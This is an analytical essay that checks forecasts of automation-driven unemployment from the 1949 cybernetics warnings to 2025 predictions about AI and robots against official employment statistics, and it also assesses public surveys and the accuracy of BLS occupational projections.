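In 1949 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the car workers' union, that automatic factories would probably cause a crisis within ten to twenty years. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In his 1950 book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, quoted in The American Interest, he compared the automatic machine to slave labour. He wrote that anyone who competed with it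 would have to accept a slave's economic conditions, and that the resulting unemployment would make the Depression "seem a pleasant joke".

For most of the 1950s, only a minority predicted that automation would cause mass unemployment. Then a recession began in 1960, and in February 1961 *Time* ran an article called "The Automation Jobless". The article, excerpted on the economics blog Conversable Economist, raised the fear that new industries would hire far fewer people than the old ones had. By May 1961, unemployment had reached 7.1%.

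In *Cybernation*, the social scientist Donald Michael (1962) turned this fear into a forecast for the next twenty years. He coined the title word for the combination of computers and automation. Michael rejected the common argument that service industries would employ displaced factory workers, because he expected the same machines to enter shops, banks and offices. The Census Bureau had needed 4,100 people for its tabulations in 1950 but only fifty in 1960. He expected middle managers to lose their jobs as well. He also predicted that firms would mostly stop hiring instead of dismissing people, so nobody would notice the national problem until the equipment was in place. Eventually, he thought, much of the population would do public work that the government had chosen not to automate.

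Michael gave no unemployment rate and allowed that public works might stimulate enough private employment to solve the problem. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) made bolder predictions in a memorandum to President Johnson that March. Its members were writers, activists and academics, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the economists Gunnar Myrdal and Robert Heilbroner. The committee pointed out that private industry had, on its own, created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962. It expected no significant job creation in the private sector if automation spread to services. It also predicted that productivity would grow even faster than its recent 3.5% a year and that black unemployment would not fall substantially, and it said a permanent jobless class was forming. It therefore urged the government to guarantee everyone an income.

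Union leaders were generally less pessimistic. After hearings on automation in the 1950s, a congressional subcommittee reported that no witness had opposed it, including those from organised labour (quoted in the Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government*). Reuther thought that automation would remove some of the worst factory jobs and create better ones. As manufacturing jobs continued to disappear, he emphasized retraining and help for distressed towns more, according to The American Interest. These were demands to protect workers during a transition, and they made sense even if work wasn't running out.

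Some technologists disagreed with Wiener too. John Diebold, a consultant who did much to popularise the word "automation", doubted that computers would spread quickly through the economy and complained that critics argued from anecdotes. Herbert Simon predicted, far too early, that machines would be able to do any human work by 1985, but he still expected full employment to continue.

Simon based his argument on comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can write ten reports or make 100 parts in an hour, and a person can write five reports or make ten parts. The machine is faster at both, but in the time each takes to write a report, the machine could make ten parts and the person only two. As long as machine time is scarce, it makes economic sense to use the machine for parts and employ the person to write reports. Simon concluded that better machines would change which jobs people did without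 reducing the number who could find work. Under this argument, the report writer could still be poorly paid, and the argument weakens if machines become so cheap that there are enough of them for both tasks.

The table sets these forecasts against official US statistics.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1949–50 | Unemployment worse than the Depression's, probably within ten to twenty years | The highest annual rate up to 1969 was 6.8%, in 1958 |
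| Michael, 1962 | Within twenty years, much of the population in protected public work | Government's share of payroll jobs rose from 16% to 18% |
| Triple Revolution committee, 1964 | No significant private job creation if automation spread to services | Private payrolls grew by about 9.5 million between 1964 and 1969 |
| The same | No substantial fall in black unemployment | The non-white rate fell from nearly 10% to 6.4% by 1969 |
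| The same | Faster productivity growth | Growth slowed, especially after 1973 |
| Simon, 1965 | Full employment in 1985 | Unemployment was 7.2%, but a record 60% of adults had jobs |

Economists in 1965 would not have called 7.2% unemployment full employment, so Simon was only partly right, but his error was small compared with Wiener's. The committee could say that automation had not yet spread through services as it had feared, but it had presented the change as imminent.

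### The dispute over weak demand and unemployable workers

Everyone agreed that unemployment had been stubborn. It was about 3% at the end of the Korean War in 1953, and in each later boom it stopped falling at a higher level than in the last. Economists also agreed on the arithmetic, which can be written roughly as

change in unemployment rate = labour force growth + productivity growth − decline in hours − output growth

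where each term is in percentage points a year. If the labour force grows by 1.9%, output per hour grows by 2.8%, and average hours fall by 0.3%, the economy must grow by 4.4% just to keep unemployment where it is. Between 1953 and 1960 it grew by only 2.4% a year.

The equation doesn't show why output grew so slowly, or whether faster growth would help unemployed people find work. Economists who blamed weak demand, including President Kennedy's and President Johnson's Council of Economic Advisers, thought it would. In their view, the number of unemployed people depended on total spending, though automation might affect which workers lost their jobs. If the government cut taxes, households would spend more, firms would sell more, and employers would need more staff. Once few people were looking for work, employers would have to hire and train applicants they had previously rejected.

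Structuralists thought automation had changed the kind of worker employers wanted. In their view, more spending by Californians would not turn a former coal miner in Appalachia into an engineer in California. The extra spending would go to industries that needed skilled workers or few workers, and would push up wages and prices there while the miner remained unemployed. They thought the remedy had to be training, relocation or public jobs. The Triple Revolution committee went further than most structuralists, because it doubted that even these measures could restore full employment.

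Ben Seligman, who worked for a retail workers' union and had signed the memorandum, made the structuralist case in Commentary soon after Congress cut income taxes in February 1964. Supporters expected the cut to add $30 billion to demand. Seligman thought it would do little for displaced miners, packinghouse workers or car workers, and compared using it against hard-core unemployment to "trying to light a match to Antarctica". He thought mature industries such as cars and steel were unlikely to increase sales enough to replace the jobs they had lost. He also had little faith in existing training programmes, because only about 17,000 people had found a use for their federal retraining in 1963.

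This gave the two sides different predictions about the same policy.

| Question | Weak-demand prediction | Structuralist prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would unemployment fall to about 4%? | Yes | No, or only with shortages of skilled workers and rising prices | It fell to 4.0% by the end of 1965 |
| Would the least educated benefit? | Yes, the most | Very little | Unemployment among people with eight years of school or less fell from 7.6% to 5.9% in 1965 |
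| Would mature industries hire again? | Yes, if sales grew | Unlikely | The car industry grew from about 755,000 jobs in 1964 to over 900,000 in 1969 |

Unemployment fell from an average of 5.7% in 1963 to 3.5% in 1969. Inflation rose from just over 1% to more than 5% over the same period, which partly supports the structuralists' expectation of shortages, but most of the increase came after unemployment had fallen below 4%.

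### Vietnam and the draft

The tax cut was only part of the reason for this fall in unemployment. Unemployment had been declining since 1961, and the Vietnam War increased military spending and conscription. The war cannot explain the early part of the fall, because unemployment was already down to about 4.5% in mid-1965, before most of the military build-up. It probably explains much of the later decline.

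War spending makes the effect of the tax cut harder to measure, but it doesn't make the structuralists right. Military orders raise demand just as consumer spending does, and if automation had made several million people unemployable, neither would have given them jobs. The Triple Revolution committee itself had argued that military and space spending was holding unemployment down, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that demand could no longer create jobs.

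The draft is a more serious problem because it removed young men from the civilian labour force. The armed forces had about 870,000 more members in 1968 than in 1964. If all the additional members would otherwise have been unemployed, the 1968 unemployment rate would have been about 4.6% instead of 3.6%. Even under that extreme assumption, the rate is lower than it was before the tax cut. This estimate leaves out young men who stayed at college to avoid the draft, but many of them would otherwise have had jobs.

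Structuralists could also object that the unemployment rate leaves out people who give up looking for work. But the overall participation rate rose from 58.7% in 1964 to 60.1% in 1969. Women accounted for the rise, while men's participation continued its slow decline, so the objection may be right about some men. Unemployment also still differed widely between groups despite the prosperity, and 12% of teenagers in the labour force were unemployed in 1969.

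### The 1966 National Commission

Congress had responded to the alarm in 1964 by creating a commission of business executives, union leaders and academics, including Reuther and the economist Robert Solow. Its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, 1966), appeared in February 1966, when unemployment was 3.8%.

The commissioners blamed the high unemployment of the previous decade on weak demand. They accepted that technology had been a major cause of particular workers losing their jobs, but concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". They compared the labour market to a queue in which employers start with the applicants they like best and go further back only when they need more people. Education could improve a person's place in the queue, but it did not determine how many people were hired.

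The National Commission also expected no sharp break in technical progress over the next decade, based on evidence about adoption lags. A study of twenty major innovations found that the average time from basic discovery to commercial introduction had fallen from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 14 years after the Second World War. Another study found that half the firms in an industry could then take up to fifteen more years to adopt an innovation. The Commission inferred that almost any innovation that could greatly affect the economy by 1975 must already be in commercial development. This was a sensible way to make a ten-year forecast. The microprocessor, for example, went on sale in 1971 and had little effect on total employment by 1975.

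Although the commissioners rejected the Triple Revolution committee's diagnosis, they recommended some similar remedies, including a minimum family income and public jobs for people private employers would not hire. Reuther and four other members thought the report lacked urgency but agreed that the problems had economic solutions and that the obstacles were mainly political. Two other members complained that the report said too little about the benefits of technology.

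At the commission's request, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected employment in 1975. The table compares its main figures with later official counts.

| Measure | 1964 | Projected for 1975 | Actual 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in work | 70.4 million | 88.7 million | About 87 million |
| Non-farm payroll jobs | 58.2 million | 75.9 million | 76.9 million |
| Manufacturing jobs | 17.3 million | 19.7 million | 18.3 million |
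| Jobs in services and miscellaneous industries | 8.6 million | 12.3 million | 13.9 million |
| Government jobs | 9.6 million | 14.8 million | 14.7 million |
| Unemployment rate | 5.2% | 3% (assumed) | 8.5% |

(The published 1975 count of people in work is 85.8 million, but it leaves out 14- and 15-year-olds, whom the 1964 figure includes. Adding them gives roughly 87 million.)

The official projection of total employment was about 2% too high. A simple forecast that added 1.1 million jobs a year, the average for 1960 to 1965, would have given 82.5 million, about 5% too low. The official projection was therefore more accurate than an extension of the recent trend, and far more accurate than any forecast that work would disappear.

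But the employment projection was close partly because two errors cancelled out. The 3% unemployment rate was an assumption about government policy, and the actual rate was nearly three times as high after the oil shock and recession of 1973–75. But many more people, especially women, joined the labour force than the Bureau had expected. If the labour force had grown only as much as projected, the higher unemployment rate would have left employment several million below the Bureau's figure. The recession also accounts for the error in manufacturing, which had employed just over 20 million people in 1974.

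The National Commission had said that if unemployment rose again, public policy would be to blame and not technology. It was right about technology, since productivity growth was slowing when unemployment rose, but too confident in blaming policy. According to The American Interest, Daniel Bell, a commissioner, said that any modern economy could have full employment if its government was willing to use its fiscal powers. But in 1975 prices rose by about 9% while one worker in twelve was unemployed, and more government spending to reduce unemployment risked making inflation worse. Hardly any economist on either side of the automation debate had planned for high inflation and high unemployment together.

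### What the public and workers expected

There is much less evidence on lay people, and most of it concerns worry. The technocracy clubs attracted many members, but some may have joined out of curiosity or because the clubs promised them $20,000 a year. Howard Bowen, the chairman of the National Commission, wrote in the introduction to its report that the commission existed perhaps mainly because of the belief that technology was a major source of unemployment. He also wrote that the vast majority of people accepted technological change as beneficial. Both could be true, but neither gives the share of people who expected mass unemployment.

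The 1930 census asked unemployed people why they had no job. According to Jerome, only 4.2% of those who had lost their jobs and were looking for work gave a reason in the category "industrial policy", which included the introduction of machines. Over a third gave answers such as "no work". Jerome thought the 4.2% was too low because dismissed workers often don't know why they were dismissed. The census question was about the past, and Eva Mueller's 1967 survey of American workers dealt mainly with their own jobs. Comparing the public fairly with experts would require a poll that asked people what they thought would happen to total employment by a stated date, so the public gets no score on this question for the period.

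### Which experts were right, and why

Economists who blamed unemployment on weak demand made the best forecasts of the 1960s. Despite informed opposition, the Council's economists predicted that unemployment would fall by a third after 1963 and that the least educated would benefit. Someone who simply denied that machines would cause mass unemployment would also have been right, but would have had no reason to expect either result, so the economists' success means more. This was only one test in one country, however, and the war complicated it.

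The economists Myrdal and Heilbroner signed the memorandum, and the technologists Diebold and Simon rejected its central fear, so the disagreement was not simply between economists and technologists. The pessimists shared a habit of treating a few bad years as the start of a permanent trend. The Triple Revolution committee projected three years of fast productivity growth and six years of high unemployment into the future, although fast productivity growth is also common in an ordinary recovery from recession.

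Predictions of mass unemployment were more accurate about individual workers than about total employment. Jerome had found that displaced people often took worse jobs, and the National Commission reported the same of many people who left farming. Farm employment fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, and some of those who left moved from rural to urban poverty. The economy created many more jobs than it eliminated, but a correct forecast of total employment was little help to a farmworker deciding whether to move to Detroit.

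## Predictions of job losses from computers and robots, 1970 to 2025

By the end of the 1970s, the microprocessor had revived the prediction that work would run out. Forecasters now expected job losses in offices as well as factories. Several gave figures and dates, so their predictions are easier to check than most from the 1960s.

### The alarm in Europe

In 1978 two French officials, Simon Nora and Alain Minc, delivered a report on computers to President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing. They thought banks and insurers could do without up to 30% of their staff within ten years. This was alarming because services had been absorbing people who left farms and factories. Nora and Minc still wanted France to computerise quickly, since they expected a country that fell behind its competitors to lose even more jobs.

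French banks kept hiring until the mid-1980s, and by 1988 they had not cut their staff by anywhere near 30%. Computers let each employee handle more transactions, but customers also made more of them. France's unemployment rate roughly doubled over the ten years, to about 9%, but this does not show that the report was right, because banks and insurers had not made the cuts that Nora and Minc thought possible.

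*The future of work* (Levitan and Johnson, 1982) described similar fears elsewhere in Europe. The British authors Clive Jenkins and Barrie Sherman had predicted that work would collapse as a social institution. British unemployment reached almost 12% in 1984, but by 2000 about two million more people had jobs than in 1979. Studies for the West German government projected that the country would have, at best, slightly more jobs in 1990 than in 1977. That forecast still looked accurate in 1985, when employment was only a little above its 1977 level, but by 1990 employment was roughly 9% above that level.

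### Robots in American factories

American forecasts of the same period concentrated on robots. A Carnegie-Mellon University study found that existing robots could technically do nearly seven million factory jobs, a third of all manufacturing employment. Levitan and Johnson pointed out that this figure did not account for how quickly firms would buy the robots. Other forecasts they collected did give dates for when robots would actually replace workers.

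| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing engineers, 1980: robots replace 20% of existing car industry jobs | 1985 | The industry had about 880,000 jobs, up from 790,000 in 1980 |
| Robot makers and users: robots replace 440,000 workers | 1990 | The country had only about 40,000 robots |
| Car workers' union: membership falls by 20% | 1990 | It fell by more than that, largely for other reasons |
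| Manufacturing engineers, 1980: automated machines do half of car assembly | 1995 | Robots did most body welding, but people still did most final assembly |

The number of robots is better evidence on the first forecast than the car industry's growth, because sales were recovering from a recession and the recovery could have hidden many jobs lost to robots. A fifth of the car industry's jobs in 1980 was about 160,000, and the country had only about 20,000 robots in 1985. Even if every robot had been in a car plant, each would have had to replace eight workers to eliminate that many jobs.

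The forecast for 1990, from a poll of 100 robot makers and users, was moderate for its time, since others were talking of robots replacing a million workers. It still implied that each robot would replace eleven people. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later estimated that each robot installed in the United States between 1990 and 2007 eliminated about 3.3 jobs. At that rate, 40,000 robots would have eliminated about 130,000 jobs, less than a third of the forecast.

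The union forecast the numbers most accurately, but its membership fell mostly because of imports, recession and new plants that it failed to organise. The forecast's accuracy is therefore little evidence of how robots affected jobs.

Levitan and Johnson correctly expected change to be gradual. Their main reason was the cost. The president of Unimation, then the largest American robot maker, had calculated that replacing just 5% of blue-collar workers in Western industrial countries would take $3 billion of investment a year for forty years. Firms also had working machinery that they could not afford to scrap.

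### Leontief and Duchin's 20 million workers

In a 1984 study, Wassily Leontief, a Nobel prize-winning economist, and Faye Duchin, a colleague at New York University, made the most ambitious forecast of the decade. They calculated that, with rapid automation, the US economy would need over 11 million fewer workers in 1990 and over 20 million fewer in 2000. Their calculation could not predict how many people would be unemployed.

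Leontief and Duchin used an input-output model. This is a large table showing what each industry must buy from the others, and how many workers of each kind it must employ, to make one unit of its product.

1. They took an official projection of the goods and services that Americans would want in 2000.
2. They worked out how many people it would take to produce all of this if technology stopped changing in 1980.
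3. They changed the table to reflect the spread of computers and robots, and worked out how many people it would take to produce exactly the same things.

The 20 million is the difference between the second and third steps, or 11.7% of the workers in the second. If ten people make 1,000 chairs a year and a new machine lets nine people make them, the method gives a saving of one worker. We can't tell from this whether that person becomes unemployed, makes another hundred chairs for customers attracted by a lower price, or finds a job in a restaurant where the chair buyers spend what they saved.

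Even with rapid automation, the model's economy needed more workers in 2000 than the country was likely to have, as the Office of Technology Assessment explained in *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985). Leontief and Duchin therefore made another calculation that assumed full employment, cutting the output for 2000 by 17.8% so that the number of jobs matched the number of workers. They wrote that it was "not yet possible to pass a final verdict" on technological unemployment by 2000.

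If 20 million people had been out of work in 2000, the US unemployment rate would have been about 14%, but it was 4.0%. People who read the figure as a forecast of unemployment were therefore wrong, but Leontief and Duchin had not made that forecast.

They warned that if schools and employers kept training people for the jobs of 1978, more than five million clerical workers and 744,000 managers could be unemployed in 1990 while a similar number of other jobs stood empty. In 1990 the United States had about seven million unemployed people across all occupations, so clerical unemployment did not reach that scale. Training had changed by then, so strictly speaking the condition was not met. However, their figures also relied on estimates of how many clerks and managers employers would want, and those estimates can be checked.

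### The argument over clerical jobs

Clerical workers were the largest occupational group in the United States. Their share of employment had grown from about one worker in ten in 1940 to one in five in 1980, and most were women. In *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, Hunt and Hunt (1986) examined the forecasts that this growth was about to end and rejected the most pessimistic ones.

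One criticism of Leontief and Duchin concerned typing. They assumed a word processor would let a typist do five times as much work, cutting the labour needed for a given amount of typing by 80%. They also assumed 70% of typists would have one by 1990. Together, these assumptions cut the labour needed by 56% (0.7 × 0.8). But the fivefold gain seems to have come from an article in a trade magazine, and other studies that Leontief and Duchin cited had found savings of 20% to 50%. With a saving of 20%, the same calculation gives a cut of only 14%.

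Hunt and Hunt also doubted that the amount of typing would stay the same. When pages are easy to correct, managers ask for more drafts, and offices send more form letters and update reports more often. In an office with one secretary, a time-saving machine frees the secretary for other tasks, but the firm still needs a secretary. If computers made insurance or banking much cheaper, customers would buy more of both.

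Hunt and Hunt also found a problem with Leontief and Duchin's assumption that only computers would raise productivity. Under that assumption, producing more food for a growing population required many more farmers, so farm employment in the model rose by 46% between 1982 and 1995, after decades of decline. Hunt and Hunt accepted that nobody believed this figure, but it affected the rest of the results because the extra farm workers were not available for other jobs.

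Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology forecast that clerical employment would fall by 22% in insurance and 10% in banking between 1980 and 2000. They assumed that breakthroughs in speech recognition and artificial intelligence would eliminate clerical jobs during the 1990s. Hunt and Hunt questioned whether anyone should base policy on the future abilities of AI, "a technology which has been kicking around research labs since the 1950s". They were right to be sceptical for the 1990s, since software that could hold a useful conversation with a bank's customers took about another thirty years.

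Hunt and Hunt themselves predicted that clerical jobs would grow at an average rate or slightly more slowly. They thought it "sheer folly" to base public policy on the chance of a decline. The table compares three forecasts for 1995 with official household survey figures. The survey figures start in 1983 because the government changed its occupational categories that year.

| Group | Leontief and Duchin, full employment version, 1982–95 | Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1982–95 | Hunt and Hunt | Outcome, 1983–95 |
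|---|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | +34% | +25% | No figure | +24% |
| Clerical workers | −1% | +26% | Average or slightly below | +12% |
| Secretaries | −7% | +26% | Some increase | About −14% |
| Managers | +11% | +28% | No figure | About +60% |

Clerical employment ended up almost exactly halfway between the Bureau's forecast and Leontief and Duchin's. Hunt and Hunt's forecast was somewhat closer, and they were right that the total would keep rising. But they had found it "extremely difficult to believe" that clerical growth could be much below average, and clerical jobs grew only half as fast as total employment.

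They did worse on secretaries, whose number they said would definitely increase. Leontief and Duchin correctly predicted a fall, although their evidence on typing was weak, and the actual fall was larger than they expected. Their prediction may have been right by luck, because word processors helped secretaries type faster, but desktop computers also let managers type their own letters, which removed much of the work. Some of the decline may also be due to secretaries being given new job titles.

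Nobody foresaw that the number of managers would increase. Part of the increase came from employers giving the title to more people, but a model in which computers replace much of a manager's work was still badly wrong.

### The Office of Technology Assessment and the later decline

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on science and technology, looked further ahead, to 2000. Its staff described two opposing effects of cheaper computing. Each piece of information would need less labour, particularly because computers would pass data to each other, so nobody would have to retype it. But cheaper information would lead organisations to collect and use more of it. The staff called the outcome a matter of judgement, but thought it most likely that growth in office jobs would slow and that the number might eventually fall.

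This cautious forecast was fairly accurate for clerical work. Between 1985 and 2000 the number of clerical workers grew by about 8%, from 17.3 million to 18.7 million, while total employment grew by 28%. The forecast was less accurate for office work as a whole. The Office of Technology Assessment had also expected automation to slow the growth of management jobs, but the number of managers rose by about 60% over the same period.

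The absolute decline came after 2000. Excluding stock clerks, whom statisticians have since moved to another category, employment in office and administrative support occupations was roughly a tenth lower in 2023 than in 2000, while total employment was about 17% higher. The agency said "eventually" without giving a date, so it earns only partial credit. Hunt and Hunt had looked only about ten years ahead and thought anything longer was guesswork, so the decline doesn't count against their forecast, but it does make their advice look worse. A woman who trained as a secretary at twenty in 1986 was only in her mid-thirties when office jobs began to disappear, and a warning about the long run would have been useful to her even without a date.

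### The End of Work

In 1995 the American writer Jeremy Rifkin argued in *The End of Work* that computers were starting to eliminate jobs in every sector at once. He thought that more than 90 million jobs in a US labour force of 124 million were potentially vulnerable to machines. He gave no date by which those jobs would go, so the figure is closer to an exposure score than a forecast. He did forecast that mass employment in private business would disappear from nearly all industrial countries in less than a century. He wanted governments to respond with shorter working weeks and support for paid work in the voluntary sector.

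Rifkin's *The End of Work* appeared just before one of the strongest American job markets in decades. Employment rose from 125 million in 1995 to 137 million in 2000, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.0%. Most of the century Rifkin was writing about is still to come, but he also repeated an estimate that less than 2% of the world's workers would be in factories by 2020. The actual share was more than 10%. Even in the United States, which had been losing factory jobs for decades, it was about 8%.

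A simple forecast that total US employment would keep growing would have been more accurate than Rifkin's. It would have been just as accurate if made in 1982, when the robot forecasts appeared. However, it would not have predicted the decline of clerical work.

### What the public expected

Four surveys indicate what people outside these debates thought. The Canadian government commissioned the Social Survey Research Centre's *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972). Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976) reported the results of a magazine's poll. *Communications of the ACM*, a computing journal, published an Australian study, *A survey of attitudes toward computers*, in the early 1980s. The polling company Ipsos asked about automation in 2017.

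| Place and year | What people considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1971 | Computers will cause unemployment | 70% agreed |
| United States and Germany, 1975 | Computers will create as many jobs as they eliminate | About 25% disagreed |
| Australia, early 1980s | The effect of computers on jobs | Much concern about people losing work |
| Ipsos, 2017 | Automation destroys more jobs than it creates | 56% agreed |

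The Canadian statement doesn't mention new jobs, so it is closer to a question about gross displacement, while the 1975 statement is about the net effect. Someone who expected computers to put 1,000 clerks out of work and create 1,000 jobs for programmers could reasonably agree with both. These results therefore don't show that the fear of computers collapsed between 1971 and 1975 and then returned.

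The Canadian survey is the best of the early ones. Interviewers visited 1,030 homes across the country in June 1971. Agreement ranged from 60% among professionals and managers to 74% among blue-collar workers, and 78% of women agreed, compared with 62% of men. Yet 73% of the sample also expected computers to bring more leisure, and more people expected a higher standard of living than did not. The typical respondent thus seems to have expected some job losses, but not a general disaster.

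Canadian employment grew by more than a third over the next ten years, which counts against any respondent who expected work to run out. But the statement had no date, and computers undoubtedly eliminated some Canadians' jobs, so the 70% can't be scored as simply wrong.

The 1975 figure is much less reliable and does not represent the American public. Creative Computing collected answers from 843 people in the United States and Germany, about a third of whom had training or experience in computing. The magazine also published a classroom exercise, *Interview* (1976), in which students filled in the same questionnaire, gave it to an adult and sent in the results. Among adults, 62.5% agreed that computers would create as many jobs as they eliminated and 16.4% disagreed. Among young people, 40.0% agreed and 29.1% disagreed.

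The table of results covered 300 adults, of whom 16.4% disagreed, and 543 young people, of whom 29.1% disagreed, so about 25% of the combined group disagreed. The magazine described these people as expecting computers to take more jobs than they created. But someone who expected computers to create far more jobs than they took could also have disagreed, because the statement said "as many".

The Australian article contrasted its respondents' worries with a 1970 North American study, in which people saw computers either as useful tools or as awesome thinking machines. It suggested that attitudes might have changed over the decade. The Canadian result makes this doubtful, since most people there already associated computers with unemployment in 1971. People who worry about job losses are also not necessarily predicting them.

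The Ipsos statement is the clearest about the net effect, but it is in the present tense and gives no time frame. Total employment was growing in most rich countries in 2017, which doesn't prove that automation was adding jobs. The 56% may have been wrong, but the usual employment figures can't show it.

### The same question for economists and the public

In 1996 the Washington Post, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard University asked 1,511 members of the US public and 250 economists with doctorates why the economy was not doing better. Respondents rated each possible reason on a list as a major reason, a minor reason or no reason at all. One listed reason was that technology was displacing workers, and the public gave it far more weight than the economists did.

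The wording and the year were the same, so the gap reflects a real disagreement. The next four years fit the economists' view. Companies invested heavily in computers, productivity growth sped up, and unemployment fell from 5.4% to 4.0%. If displacement had been a major drag on the economy, faster computerisation should have weakened it.

But respondents were asked to explain the present, so their answers can't show who was better at predicting jobs. A respondent could think that technology was hurting workers in 1996 but would help them by 2000. An economist could think that technology displaced many people and still not list it as a reason for slow growth, because displaced workers who move to more productive jobs make the economy richer.

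One survey question was whether new technology, foreign competition and corporate downsizing would be good or bad for the country twenty years later. Economists were much more optimistic than the public. But the question combined three causes and didn't mention jobs, so by 2016 someone could cite cheap computers to support the optimistic answer or closed factories in the Midwest to support the pessimistic one.

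### Two forecasts for 2025

In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of computerisation. A year later, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked experts whether AI and robots would displace more jobs than they created by 2025. Of the 1,896 people who answered, 48% said yes and 52% said no. The respondents included engineers, academics, executives and writers, but they chose to take part, so the split does not represent the views of any profession.

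Predictions that AI and robots would leave the United States with fewer jobs by 2025 were wrong. About 146 million Americans had jobs in 2014 and about 163 million in 2025, while unemployment fell from 6.2% to a little over 4%. The share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job also rose, so population growth alone doesn't explain the increase.

However, the experts were asked about jobs that AI and robots displaced and created, and AI and robots could have displaced more jobs than they created while the rest of the economy grew. Suppose they displaced two million jobs and created one million, and other causes added 18 million. Employment would rise by 17 million, and the 48% would still be right.

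Nobody has a full count of the jobs AI has eliminated or created. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded about 55,000 announced US job cuts in 2025 that employers attributed to AI. That is a tiny share of US employment, but it leaves out posts that firms never filled, and some employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. AI has also created jobs, such as building data centres and labelling training data, but no official category covers them all.

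The 52% are best judged as right if the question was about a large loss of jobs, but the exact balance of jobs lost and created is unknown. The 48% figure has no Brier score because it is a share of respondents, not a probability.

Gartner, a company that advises businesses on technology, made a much bolder prediction in the same year. Its research chief, Peter Sondergaard, said that software, robots and smart machines would take over one in three jobs by 2025. The prediction covered only the jobs lost, before counting new ones, so the growth in total employment doesn't by itself refute it. But a third of American jobs in 2014 was about 48 million. To lose that many and still end up with 17 million more, the economy would have had to create about 65 million jobs of other kinds in eleven years.

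Occupational statistics show no change of that size. Office and administrative support work was among the easiest for software to take over, but it shrank by only about a tenth in more than two decades. Gartner's forecast was therefore wrong, unless "take over" included jobs in which people merely began to use new software, in which case it hardly concerned job losses. In 2017 the company predicted instead that AI would create 2.3 million jobs by 2020 and eliminate 1.8 million, a net gain of half a million that is too small to detect in employment figures.

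## Which occupations would shrink: official projections and automation-risk scores

People who want to know which trades to avoid have mostly relied on government projections of how many people each occupation will employ, and on researchers' scores for exposure to automation, often called automation-risk scores. The best-known projections come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), and the best-known scores are the ones Frey and Osborne used to reach their 47% estimate.

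### How BLS makes its projections

BLS publishes new ten-year projections every year and now covers about 800 occupations. Its staff produce the projections in six steps, according to BLS's *Employment Projections Methods Overview*.

1. They take the Census Bureau's population projections and estimate what share of each age, sex and ethnic group will be working or looking for work. This gives the future labour force.
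2. They use a model of the whole economy to project national output, assuming full employment in the target year.
3. They divide that output into the goods and services that households, businesses, governments and foreigners will buy.
4. They use input-output tables, the same kind of table that Leontief and Duchin used, to work out how much each industry must produce.
5. They estimate how many workers each industry will need, mainly from the past relationship between its output, its wages and its hours of work.
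6. They divide each industry's workers among occupations. They start from the current staffing pattern and change it where they expect technology or something else to alter the mix.

BLS analysts make most of their judgements about particular technologies at the sixth step. Atalay (2020), in *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?*, notes that ticket agents made up 13.9% of workers at scheduled airlines in 2019. Suppose the airlines employ 500,000 people and BLS expects them to employ 550,000 in ten years. If the agents' share stays the same, their number will rise from 69,500 to 76,450. If analysts expect websites to cut the share to 10%, the projected number will fall to 55,000. The projection therefore depends on both the demand for flights and a judgement about websites.

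The BLS handbook chapter *Employment Projections* calls its results projections rather than forecasts because they rest on stated assumptions, including no major new wars and no pandemics. The most important assumption here is full employment, which rules out mass technological unemployment from the start, so BLS's projections of total employment are not evidence that such unemployment won't happen. The projections are better evidence about which occupations will gain or lose workers relative to others.

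Analysts usually change a staffing pattern only when they have clear evidence about a technology. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025) describes two such decisions. In the early 2000s, digital cameras were already replacing film, so BLS projected that the number of photographic process workers would fall by 23.6% between 2004 and 2014. It fell by two-thirds, from 86,300 to 28,800. In the 2010s, BLS made no adjustment for self-driving trucks because it expected regulation and safety concerns to delay them. The number of heavy truck drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023. BLS judged the delay much better than Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who, Atalay recalls, predicted in 2012 that self-driving cars would be widely available within five years.

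### How accurate the projections have been

*Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000* (Stekler and Thomas, 2005) compared BLS's projections from 1988 data with what happened by 2000. It also tested a simple method that assumed growth would continue as it had between 1976 and 1988. For nine broad occupational groups, BLS's average error was 5.9%, compared with 13.8% for the simple method. For industries, the two methods were about equally accurate.

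BLS was much less accurate about individual occupations. Across 338 of them, the average error was 45.2% when all occupations counted equally and 15.0% when larger occupations counted for more, so errors tended to be larger in small occupations. Only six of the twenty occupations that BLS expected to grow fastest were among the twenty that did. The correlation between the projected and actual rankings was 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

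BLS has since compared its projections with a different simple forecast, described in its *Methods of Projections Evaluation*, which assumes that every occupation will keep its current share of total employment. BLS measures error by adding up the gaps between predicted and actual shares across occupations. The table uses the BLS evaluations for 2008–18 and 2014–24 and BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2012–22. The first column covers individual occupations for 2008–18 and broader groups for the other two decades.

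| Decade | Growth or decline predicted correctly | BLS's total error, in percentage points | Error if no share had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–18 | 78% | 14.7 | 15.8 |
| 2012–22 | 77% | 17.1 | 17.8 |
| 2014–24 | 86% | 19.6 | 21.1 |

BLS did better than the lazy forecast in all three decades, but its total error was only 4% to 7% smaller, and it was closer for only 56% to 58% of occupations. The 86% figure is also not much better than the 82% that someone would have scored by predicting growth for all 22 major groups, since 18 of them grew between 2014 and 2024.

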